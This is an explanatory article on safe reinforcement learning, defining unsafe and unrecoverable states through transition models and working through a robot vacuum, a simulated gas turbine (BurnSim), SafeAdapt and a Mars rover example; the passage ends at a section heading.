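# Safety defined by state transitions in reinforcement learning, and the problem of needing a model of the environment

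## States, actions, transitions and models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and simulated industrial plants. Because the agent learns by trial and error, some trials can break things or hurt people, and safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with this. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

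One long-standing approach defines an action as unsafe if it can lead to damage, or to a situation in which no later action is sure to prevent damage. This definition is harder to apply than to state, because someone has to know what an action leads to before the agent carries it out.

### A vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward and a discount factor.

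Take a robot vacuum cleaner on an upstairs landing. It can be in the middle of the landing, at the edge of the top step, in its dock, or at the bottom of the stairs in pieces. From the middle it can drive to the edge or to the dock. At the edge it can back up to the middle, or it can sweep along the step, where most of the dust lies. Suppose the wheels slip now and then, so that

$$P(\text{edge}\mid\text{edge, sweep}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{bottom}\mid\text{edge, sweep}) = 0.05.$$

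In general, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A transition is one step of experience and consists of the state, the action and the state that follows, called the successor state or next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how the machine got to the edge.

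Let the reward be 1 for every sweep along the step that does not end in a fall, and 0 for anything else. The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, driving to the edge and then sweeping twice without a slip earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

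The agent does not know the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 at the start, so it has to try actions to learn about them. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, it takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that has looked best so far. If the machine chooses entirely at random at the edge, half its choices are sweeps, and each choice has a 2.5% chance of causing a fall. After a hundred such choices, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%. If ε is 0.1 and backing up has looked best so far, the chance drops to 0.25% per choice, and it takes a thousand choices to reach the same 92%. Less exploration delays the fall, but the machine will eventually fall if ε stays above zero and it keeps returning to the edge.

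Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that no exploration method with this kind of random component is safe. García and Fernández add that a random explorer must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. Their recurring example is a model helicopter, which ε-greedy exploration may crash repeatedly.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible transitions by assuming ergodicity, which means that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. The agent can then undo any mistake. This assumption fails in most settings where safety matters. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that falls down the stairs cannot climb back up.

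Cleverer exploration does not help by itself either, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents guaranteed, in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate, to eventually behave as well as is still possible for them. A robot that has destroyed itself by falling down the stairs meets this standard, since no policy would do better from there. To have this guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward for ever. Every event one can describe, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either happens at some point or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as incapacitation.

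The theorem depends heavily on the phrase "any environment", which means that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who builds in the fact that stairs are dangerous has ruled some out. The same paper's remedy, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, also brings in outside knowledge.

### Safe states, safe actions and safe policies

"Safe" can describe a state, an action in a state, or a whole policy, and writers do not always say which they mean.

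To define safety by states, the designer lists the unsafe ones. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as a common choice in robotics, where the agent must avoid a given set of unsafe states. A state on the list is a failure state, and actually entering one is a safety violation. In the landing example, the only state on the list is the bottom of the stairs.

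Whether an action is safe depends on the state in which the agent takes it. A robot vacuum cleaner can drive forward safely in the middle of a landing, but not at the edge. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe two checks for verifying that an action is safe in a given state. The first works out every state the action could produce, with a margin for error, and confirms that none of them is a failure. The second confirms that each of those states still offers some action that keeps the system safe until the end of the task. This is needed because failure can be unavoidable before it happens, as when a vacuum cleaner has its front wheels over the step but has not yet fallen. Hans and colleagues had earlier defined safety for states, actions and policies using a single concept, the "fatal" transition, which itself does damage.

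A policy produces long sequences of states, so its safety depends on what happens over a whole run. A safety constraint can limit either the expected number of visits to unsafe states or the probability of at least one visit. The probability is never larger than the expected number, because a run with three visits counts three times in the expectation and once in the probability. A limit on the expected number therefore also limits the probability. Researchers often use this limit because the expected number is easier to calculate with, and accept that it is stricter than necessary.

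The probability version goes back in reinforcement learning to work that Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) present in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They start from a set $\Phi$ of error states, their name for failure states, in which the agent's run ends. The risk of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the probability of ending up in one of them:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = P(s_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid s_0 = s).$$

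A vacuum cleaner that always sweeps at the edge has a risk of 1 from there because it never stops sweeping, even though each sweep has only a 5% chance of an accident. One that backs up and then docks has a risk of 0. If a vacuum cleaner at the edge sweeps or backs up with equal probability, and docks once it is in the middle, its risk from the edge satisfies $\rho = \tfrac12(0.05 + 0.95\rho)$, which gives about 4.8%.

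The same idea yields a risk for a single action, followed by the policy from then on. For any state that is not itself terminal,

$$\bar Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^{\pi}(s').$$

Under the coin-tossing policy, sweeping at the edge has a risk of about 9.5% and backing up has none. The risk formula includes the transition probabilities, so anyone using it to compute the risk of an untried action needs to know them.

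Geibel and Wysotzki argue against relying on a large negative reward to prevent an accident such as a fall. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure passes some limit. The return measures the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to count an explosion that may kill people in the same quantity. With a penalty, the operator also does not know how likely an explosion is. Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to maximise the return among policies whose risk stays below a threshold $\omega$ that the user sets.

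The test case is a six-by-six grid with error states along two sides and one of the two goals right beside them. On 21% of moves, the agent goes in a direction it did not choose. With the risk limit $\omega$ set to 0.13, the highest-value policy averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two squares. The lowest-risk policy averaged 0.442, only 0.018 less. The example also counts against the older practice of measuring risk by the variance of returns, because a policy that went to the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that went to the goals.

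### Safe at the end or safe throughout

None of these definitions specifies whether the agent must be safe during training or only afterwards. A vacuum cleaner that falls forty times in training and then docks without fault has learned a safe policy, but the falls caused damage that has to be repaired.

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) puts a cost $C(s,a,s')$ on every transition and requires that it never exceed a set limit. It sorts methods by whether they meet this requirement only after convergence or with every intermediate policy during training. The first group needs fewer assumptions and can benefit from exploring unsafe states, since what the agent finds there may improve its reward. This is reasonable in a simulator, or where early mistakes are mild. The second group removes the danger during training, but usually needs a good deal of prior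 knowledge and restricts exploration to a smaller region.

### Learning with a model and without one

A dynamics model is a description of which successor states an action can produce and how likely each one is. It may come from a textbook or from data. A model-based learner uses one to work out the consequences of actions it has not yet taken. A model-free learner does without, and adjusts its estimates directly after each transition. In Q-learning, the best-known example, the agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for the return it expects from each action and updates it by

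$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The probabilities $P$ do not appear. The successor state that actually occurred takes their place.

Geibel and Wysotzki learn the risk in much the same way, by updating $\bar Q$ from observed transitions, so they need no equations for the process. García and Fernández point out that the agent has to enter error states repeatedly before its estimate of the risk is any good. This is harmless in simulation, but on a real plant these are the states the method is meant to avoid. Later methods that learn a "safety critic", an estimate of the chance of failure, have the same problem.

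Model-based learning is not inherently safer, because an agent that collects its own data must visit the parts of the world that the model is to cover. García and Fernández warn that an aggressive search for an accurate model can itself cause a catastrophe.

How an agent learns its task is also separate from how its actions are checked. The methods that Krasowski and colleagues review all combine a model-free learner with a safety check that relies on a model. That model can be much cruder than the real system, as long as it covers all of the system's possible safety-relevant behavior. A check based on such a model will reject some harmless actions but will not allow a harmful one. Krasowski and colleagues think hard guarantees can't be achieved when no such model exists.

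How much anyone knows of the dynamics is a matter of degree, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish three levels among methods that correct an agent's actions during training:

- With "white-box" dynamics the designer has the equations of the system. Proofs of safety are then fairly direct, but such equations are rarely available outside controlled settings with well-understood physics.
- With "black-box" dynamics nobody need have the equations, but there is something to query, such as a detailed simulator of the machine. The checker feeds in the present state and a proposed action, looks at the state that comes out, and searches for a nearby action if the result is bad. Access of this kind can be expensive, and risky if the thing queried is the real system.
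- With learned dynamics the model comes from recorded transitions. Zhao and colleagues consider this the most promising way to do without the other two, provided that researchers can keep the mismatch between model and reality under control. One method of this kind needs samples on a grid over the whole state space. At ten values per dimension, a system with six dimensions already takes a million points.

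Methods that assume less give weaker safety guarantees. A method with exact equations can guarantee that no violation will occur, while one with a learned model can usually guarantee only that violations are unlikely. Methods that assume almost nothing apply to far more systems but guarantee little about any single step.

This knowledge is needed to judge actions in advance, but not to define safety. Anyone who has the list of failure states can go through a record of the vacuum cleaner's day and mark the step from the edge to the bottom of the stairs as a violation, without knowing how often wheels slip. A condition on the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ also has a definite meaning even if nobody has measured them. For example, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay within a safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$,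 while the transition function is unknown. To reject the sweep before it happens, however, the agent or its designer needs some knowledge of the successor states, even if only a rough estimate of the danger or a rule to stay where nothing has gone wrong so far.

Methods differ mainly in how they obtain knowledge of the environment's dynamics, and four questions help compare them. What counts as unsafe? What must someone know about the dynamics before the agent acts? Does that knowledge come from an engineer, a simulator, a teacher or the agent's own past experience? How much damage does the method allow, how much data and computing time does it need, and how many useful actions does it keep the agent from trying?

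## A gas turbine: fatal transitions and states from which damage is unavoidable

A gas turbine that runs at high output can start to hum as oscillations develop in the combustion chamber. Strong oscillations fatigue the material and increase wear, according to Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), so operators want as much power as they can get without heavy humming. Hans and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, used this conflict to test their method of safe exploration. Their simulation, BurnSim, has only two variables, and its equations are simple enough to work through by hand.

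### Nine definitions in a chain

Hans and colleagues start from the reward. The designer sets a safety threshold $\tau$, and everything else follows from that number and from which states can follow which:

1. A transition $(s,a,r,s')$ is fatal if its reward $r$ is below $\tau$.
2. An action is fatal in a state if it has a positive probability of producing a fatal transition.
3. A state is supercritical if no policy that starts there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
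4. An action is supercritical if it has a positive probability of leading to a supercritical state.
5. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but offers at least one fatal or supercritical action.
6. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but may lead to a critical state.
7. A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical.
8. An action is safe if it is not fatal, supercritical or critical.
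9. A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and gets from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of steps, none of them fatal.

The designer has to choose the rewards with this use in mind. In the landing example, a fall and a trip to the dock both earned 0, so no threshold could separate them. If a fall earned −10 instead, a threshold of −1 would work.

With that change, sweeping at the edge is a fatal action. The edge is a critical state, because the vacuum cleaner can still back up, and the middle of the landing is a safe state. Once its front wheels are over the step, the vacuum cleaner is in a supercritical, or unrecoverable, state. Driving from the middle to the edge is a critical action. A safe policy never takes that action, so it leaves the dust on the top step.

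The third definition refers to the whole future, but it can be applied one step at a time, because a state is supercritical exactly when every action there is fatal or supercritical. If there are finitely many states and actions, one can find the supercritical states by first marking the states where every action is fatal. One then repeatedly marks the states where every action is either fatal or may lead to a marked state, until no new state qualifies.

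This calculation uses the dynamics only to determine which successor states are possible. A 5% chance of slipping and a one-in-a-billion chance give the same result, whereas the risk that Geibel and Wysotzki calculate would differ greatly between them. The definitions are therefore so strict that if every action in a plant carries some tiny chance of damage, every state is supercritical and no safe policy exists. Hans and colleagues exclude such plants by requiring that a safe policy exists and that exploration begins in a safe state.

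### The BurnSim turbine

A state in BurnSim consists of the fuel $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$, which is zero or more. The agent can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. The fuel always stays below 1, so the highest setting is 0.95. The next humming depends on the new fuel setting:

$$h_{t+1} = \max\!\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right).$$

Each step thus multiplies the humming by twice the fuel. Above a fuel of 0.50 the humming grows, and below 0.50 it shrinks until it reaches a floor of one fifth of the fuel. The reward is

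$$r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

and the threshold $\tau$ is −1. The first term rewards output. The second is a penalty for humming above the floor, and it stays tiny for a long time because of the division by 5 and the square. A transition to fuel 0.50 becomes fatal only when the humming exceeds 7.17, and a transition to fuel 0.95 only when it exceeds 10.93.

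Holding the fuel at 0.50 with the humming at its minimum earns a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. At any higher constant setting, the humming grows until a fatal transition occurs. The optimal policy, which Hans and colleagues derived analytically, earns an average of 1.166 per step, so it must vary the fuel.

### Two states with almost the same reward

Suppose the fuel is at 0.95 and the humming is either 0.4 or 0.5. The rewards for arriving in these two states are both about 3.61 and differ by only 0.002. The obvious way to reduce the humming is to cut the fuel at every step. The table shows the humming and then the reward as the fuel falls. The last column comes from a slightly wrong model, discussed below.

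| Step | Fuel | Start at humming 0.4 | Start at humming 0.5 | Forecast for 0.5 with factor 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 / 3.61 | 0.50 / 3.61 | 0.50 / 3.61 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.22 / 2.85 | 1.53 / 2.82 | 1.38 / 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.94 / 1.94 | 3.67 / 1.75 | 2.99 / 1.93 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 5.35 / 0.60 | 6.68 / −0.03 | 4.91 / 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 6.42 / −0.15 | 8.02 / −1.06 | 5.60 / 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 7.06 / −0.72 | 8.82 / −1.83 | 5.85 / −0.11 |
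| 9 | 0.50 | 7.06 / −0.94 | 8.82 / −2.04 | 5.56 / −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 6.35 / −0.76 | 7.94 / −1.65 | 4.75 / −0.06 |

A turbine that starts at humming 0.4 avoids a fatal transition. Its lowest reward is −0.94, just above the threshold, when the fuel reaches 0.50. A turbine that starts at humming 0.5 makes a fatal transition at the seventh step, when the reward falls to −1.06 with the fuel at 0.60.

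No sequence of actions can prevent damage to the turbine that starts at 0.5. The fuel changes by 0.05 at a time, so every route down to 0.50 passes through all the settings in between, and any extra step multiplies the humming further. When the fuel reaches 0.50, the humming is at least 8.82, well over the limit of 7.17. If the fuel never comes down that far, the humming grows without bound. The state is therefore supercritical, although its reward is among the highest in the simulation.

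At fuel 0.95, the turbine can recover only if the humming is below about 0.406. Keeping the fuel at 0.95 for one step raises the humming from its minimum at this fuel level, 0.19, to 0.36, and the turbine can still recover. A second such step raises it to 0.69, and damage is then certain. Hans and colleagues say the particular difficulty of BurnSim is that many states look safe by their current reward but inevitably lead to a fatal transition.

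### A model that is wrong by five per cent

Now suppose someone estimates the factor 2 in the humming equation as 1.9. The last column of the table gives the resulting forecast for the turbine at humming 0.5. The lowest reward in the forecast is −0.19, so a controller relying on this model would classify the state as safe enough to enter and then cut the fuel. The real turbine would suffer damage seven steps later.

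The model looks good over a single step. It predicts a humming of 0.855 where the true value is 0.9. But each forecast becomes the input to the next, so the error compounds, and by the seventh step the predicted humming is 5.60 instead of 8.02, or 30% too low. The model puts the border at fuel 0.95 at about 0.64 instead of 0.406, and every state in between passes as recoverable. (Strictly, these states would count as critical and not as safe, because even in the model keeping the fuel at 0.95 would be a mistake.)

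An error in the other direction does less harm. With a factor of 2.1, the model predicts that a turbine starting at humming 0.4 will reach 10.9 by the time the fuel is down to 0.50. The agent would avoid a state it could have explored, and the turbine would survive.

### Judging actions by the lowest reward to come

Hans and colleagues do not give the agent the BurnSim equations. Their method uses what they call a safety function to judge an action before the agent takes it. They think engineers can hardly ever write this function in advance for a real plant, so the agent learns it from the data it collects while exploring.

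It learns a function, $R^{\pi}_{\min}(s,a)$, which gives the lowest reward that will occur if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a backup policy $\pi$. If this minimum is below $\tau$, the action is unsafe. In BurnSim, the engineers' backup policy raises the fuel when it is at or below 0.40 and lowers it otherwise. At fuel 0.95 and humming 0.4, cutting the fuel therefore has a minimum of −0.94, as in the table. If the agent keeps the fuel unchanged for one step before the backup policy takes over, the minimum is −6.09.

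The estimate is a single number for everything that follows, so errors cannot build up through a chain of one-step forecasts. The agent records how low the reward fell after each trial and fits a quadratic function of fuel and humming to these minimums. It has to extrapolate for untried actions. In a run without accidents, every recorded minimum is at or above −1, so the agent must predict where the fatal region begins using only data from outside it.

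The estimate also depends on how good the backup policy is. If the backup policy returns the agent to safety after an action, that action was certainly not supercritical. But when the backup policy would fail, a better one might still succeed. A poor backup policy therefore makes the agent too cautious, but not reckless, as long as the estimates are right.

The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and cannot pick an action that it knows to be safe, in order to lead the system back to known states. Hans and colleagues point out that existing plants often have a basic controller that can serve as the backup policy, provided that it acts safely. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) gives a later example, in which a robot drives around on a table. When the robot comes too close to the edge, a backup policy written by the designer turns it until it no longer faces the edge.

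Where no such controller exists, the agent has to learn a backup policy from recorded transitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable because it maximises a sum, and a policy can make up for one fatal transition with high rewards later. Hans and colleagues change the equation that defines the value of an action, known as the Bellman optimality equation, so that the policy maximises the lowest reward still to come:

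$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\!\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for the transition from $s$ to $s'$. The inner minimum is the smaller of the immediate reward and the best guarantee available afterwards. The outer minimum is over all possible successor states, whereas the usual equation averages over them, weighted by probability. A constant lower than every reward also solves the equation, so the calculation has to find a non-trivial solution.

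That solution fits the definitions, since a state is supercritical when even its best action has a value below $\tau$. At fuel 0.95, the best value is −0.94 for humming 0.4 and −2.04 for humming 0.5. However, computing these values exactly requires all the possible transitions, so a learner that has seen only some of them gets an approximation.

### Exploring level by level

The safety function is least reliable far from the data, so Hans and colleagues have the agent extend the explored area gradually. The starting state has level 0. When the agent discovers a new state by trying an action, that state gets a level one higher than the state before it. A new state reached under the backup policy gets the same level as the state before it. The agent tries every action that the safety function allows in every state of one level before moving on to the next level.

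To do this, the agent has to return to states with untried actions. In a small deterministic system, it can build a graph of the states it has seen and the actions that connect them, then search it for a path. For larger systems, Hans and colleagues group similar states into clusters and solve a small reinforcement learning problem with a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

The graph is in effect a dynamics model of the explored region, so the method is not entirely model-free. But the agent uses the graph to travel between known states, and relies on the safety function to judge actions it has not tried.

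Hans and colleagues report two experiments. In one, the agent had the engineers' backup policy and planned its paths on a graph, with the humming rounded to the nearest fiftieth. In the other, it learned its backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher and planned with clusters. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that is safe to explore.

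The agent with the teacher's data covered less. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short recording, which left the learned backup policy less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected some actions earlier than necessary.

The data from both experiments were good enough to learn from. Dynamic programming, which calculates values directly from the recorded transitions, produced policies that averaged a reward of 1.164 for the graph-based experiment and 1.132 for the one with the teacher. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which trains a neural network on the same records, reached the optimum of 1.166 both times. The engineers' backup policy on its own ends up alternating between fuel 0.40 and 0.45 and averages about 0.73, so the policies learned through exploration had average rewards some 60% higher.

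BurnSim is an easy case because it has only two variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues list stochastic systems with clustered states, high-dimensional state spaces and errors in the safety function as open problems. Errors in the safety function are the most serious problem for a method that has to extrapolate to dangerous states. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that a method cannot guarantee safety from a best estimate of the dynamics if it ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

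### From the simulation to real turbines

Hans and colleagues also wanted to apply their method to a real plant. Siemens did bring reinforcement learning to its turbines, but the learning used recorded data. Steffen Udluft, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, explains in Siemens' *Maschinenlernen* (2017) that reinforcement learning then usually needed so much data that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply it. He developed a method that needs far less. By 2017 Siemens had a controller in pilot use on large turbines in the United States and South Korea.

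The controller adjusts how fuel is distributed among the burners. Siemens reported that in one test, after an expert had set the turbine by hand for the lowest nitrogen oxide emissions, emissions fell by another 20% within two minutes of the controller taking over. The controller needed a few weeks of learning on each turbine before it could make useful changes by itself. The current product is Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*, which the company describes as based on reinforcement learning "on collected data".

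Learning from records avoids the danger of experimenting on the machine, but it brings back the problem of model error. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that may not explore, with turbine control as their example. They train neural networks on the log to predict the next state, then train a policy inside these models. Such a policy may drift towards states where the models wrongly predict good results, and so do very well in simulation but badly on the real system. In BurnSim with a factor of 1.9, the states between humming 0.41 and 0.64 at full fuel would be of this kind. Swazinna and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising actions that would have been unlikely under whatever controller produced the log.

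### SafeAdapt: labelling actions by their next state

Later papers still use the 2008 definitions or close variants of them. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) applies the terms "fatal" and "supercritical" to logs of training runs, but relaxes "supercritical" to mean that no *known* policy avoids failure. This requires only the recorded transitions, but if there are few of them, every state of a failed run may look supercritical because nobody recorded a way out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines irrecoverable states similarly and assumes that failure follows within a fixed number of steps.

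*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, April 2026) uses the part of the chain that concerns a single step. Its method, SafeAdapt, is for an agent that has learned to do one task safely and then has to learn another. Further training can make a neural network forget what it knew, including how to stay out of danger. SafeAdapt is meant to guarantee, before the new training starts, that the agent will remain safe in the old task.

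They begin with a set of failure states $S_u$ and label each action by

$$U(s,a) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad P(s' \in S_u \mid s,a) > 0,$$

and by 0 otherwise. An action is unsafe if any possible successor is a failure state, however unlikely. This is the 2008 definition of a fatal action, with a list of failure states in place of the reward threshold.

Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often supply such labels without knowing the full dynamics. In Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses an icy grid with holes, the rule is that moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. The engineer needs to know every place where a move made next to a hole might end, but not any probabilities or what happens far from the holes. If the agent could slide sideways on the ice, the rule would have to forbid more moves.

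The label does not cover states from which failure is unavoidable but still several steps away. Anisimov and colleagues exclude such states by assuming that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one. This assumption does not hold in BurnSim. For a turbine at fuel 0.95 and humming 0.5, six fuel cuts in a row would be labelled safe. After the sixth cut, with the fuel at 0.65, lowering, keeping and raising the fuel are all fatal.

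Where the assumption holds, SafeAdapt can certify a policy in advance. The policy is a neural network that gives a probability to each action, and at deployment the agent takes the most probable one. The method has three stages:

- It lists every state in which some action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. This requires a finite number of states and actions.
- It computes a box around the trained network's parameters, within which every network picks a safe action in every listed state. The original network must itself pass the test.
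- It trains the agent on the new task by any gradient-based method. After each update, it moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of a certified region of parameters for other kinds of machine learning. The region is a box that gives each parameter a range of values. A larger box leaves more room for new learning, so the algorithm makes it as large as it can. To check a box, SafeAdapt passes the ranges through the network, layer by layer, and gets a lower bound on the probability of the safe actions.

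This bound must be high enough to guarantee that the most probable action is safe. If a state has $m$ safe actions with a combined probability above $m/(m+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. A simple majority is not enough. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the agent takes the unsafe one, even though the safe actions have a combined probability of 0.61.

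Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages but does not forbid changes to important parameters. They ran each method ten times. On a four-by-four Frozen Lake, all three methods learned the new task perfectly, but only 10% of runs were still safe on the old task after unrestricted retraining and 60% after elastic weight consolidation, compared with 100% after SafeAdapt. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt was again always safe on the old task, but its success rate on the new one was 88%, while the other methods reached 100%.

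The guarantee covers only the old task, so it does not protect the agent from the holes in the new one. It also does not protect against random actions during training, or ensure that the box contains a policy that performs well on the new task. Anisimov and colleagues expect the boxes to become too restrictive for larger networks, because the calculated ranges widen with every layer.

### Looking further ahead with an uncertain model

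Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, keep the longer view that SafeAdapt gives up. They call a state viable if some policy can keep the system out of failure states for $T$ steps with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. All other states are unviable, which corresponds to supercritical. The definition includes a time limit and a small permitted risk $\delta$ because their systems have random disturbances of unlimited size, so no policy could guarantee that the system never fails. They call any state that is not a failure state "safe", so the turbine at fuel 0.95 and humming 0.5 would be safe in their sense, but unviable if $T$ is at least 7.

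The agent gets a list of failure states and some initial data. It learns several dynamics models and treats disagreement between them as a sign that their predictions are unreliable. A filter trained inside the models then corrects actions that would lead to failure or to states where the predictions are unreliable. As new data arrive, the reliable region grows and the filter can allow more actions. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and of a two-legged walker, this method had at most a hundredth as many failures during training as established methods.

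Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the models are inside the region that the agent treats as reliable. If all the models had learned a factor of 1.9 for the turbine, their predictions would agree, and the filter would let the agent enter the state with humming 0.5.

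## A Mars rover: safety as being able to return

In 2009 NASA's rover Spirit was driving beside a low plateau on Mars when its wheels broke through a crust and sank into soft sand. Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* reported that, after months of trying to free it, NASA declared it a "stationary research platform" in January 2010. NASA still hoped to use the rover for science at that spot for months or years. A designer who had listed only crashes and broken parts as failure states would have missed the possibility of getting stuck in sand.

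Moldovan and Abbeel propose a definition of safety that covers this kind of mishap. An agent is safe as long as it can get back to where it started. Nobody has to list failure states or set a threshold on the reward, because neither a crashed helicopter nor a stuck rover can return. The definition also accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics, something Moldovan and Abbeel found missing from the work of Hans and colleagues.

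### Getting home when recalled

Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition of safety on ergodicity, the property that the agent can get from any state to any other. An environment can lack this property even if nothing in it breaks. In one of their examples, a skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift back up.

The agent could refuse to go anywhere unless its return is certain, but then it could hardly move, since most physical systems have some tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks them. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level $\delta$, such as 0.98. (Here $\delta$ is the required chance of success. In the definition by Eisele and colleagues it was the permitted risk.) Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$. Its exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

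$$E_{\beta}\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

The quantity $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches its home state $s_0$ and 0 if it never does. The innermost expectation is therefore the chance of getting home from $S_T$, the agent's state when it is recalled. The middle expectation averages over the possible values of $S_T$. The outermost averages over the possible dynamics $P$, using the agent's belief $\beta$ as the probability distribution. In the Mars simulation described below, the chance of recall at each step is one in a thousand, so the agent has about a thousand steps on average before it is recalled.

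Because the outer average is taken over possible worlds, a policy with a 10% risk of not returning in every world counts the same as one that always returns in nine worlds out of ten and never returns in the tenth. The formula also sets no deadline for the return, although Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that does.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

The formula is awkward to work with, but Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions. They draw these counterexamples as small abstract diagrams, and each has an equivalent for a rover.

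The simplest alternative is a list of permitted states and actions. Suppose one action takes the rover across a patch of sand and back to its base, with a 10% chance of getting stuck for good, and the required safety level is 0.8. The chance that the rover can still get home is 0.9 after one crossing, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so a policy that crosses twice and then stays at the base is safe, but one that crosses three times is not. If the rover crosses at every step until the recall, its chance of getting home is about 1%. All these policies use the same action in the same state, so a list can't allow the first two crossings and forbid the third. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies.

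This counterexample depends on tolerating some risk. Under the 2008 definitions, any chance of damage makes an action fatal, so a list of forbidden actions is enough.

A second alternative is to require only that a way home probably exists. A rover might be in a basin with two exits, one leading home and the other ending in a pit, and believe that each is equally likely to be the way home. A way home certainly exists, so this condition is met, but the rover does not know which exit to take. Moldovan and Abbeel's formula requires a single return policy for all the possible worlds, and here no such policy has more than a 50% chance of getting the rover home.

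The formula is slightly pessimistic because it fixes the return policy in advance and doesn't account for anything the rover might learn on the way, such as what the two exits look like from the floor of the basin.

The third alternative is to average the transition probabilities over the belief and plan as if the averages were the true dynamics. Suppose the basin has a single exit, a slope. There is a 50% chance that the slope is gentle, so that every attempt to climb it succeeds. Otherwise it is too steep, and every attempt leaves the rover where it was. The rover's chance of getting home is 0.5, no matter how often it tries.

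In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5. The chance of getting out is then 0.75 after two attempts, 0.969 after five and 0.999 after ten. With unlimited attempts it is 1, so a planner using the averages would allow the descent at any safety level. The averages leave out the fact that if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

### Why the exact condition is hard to check

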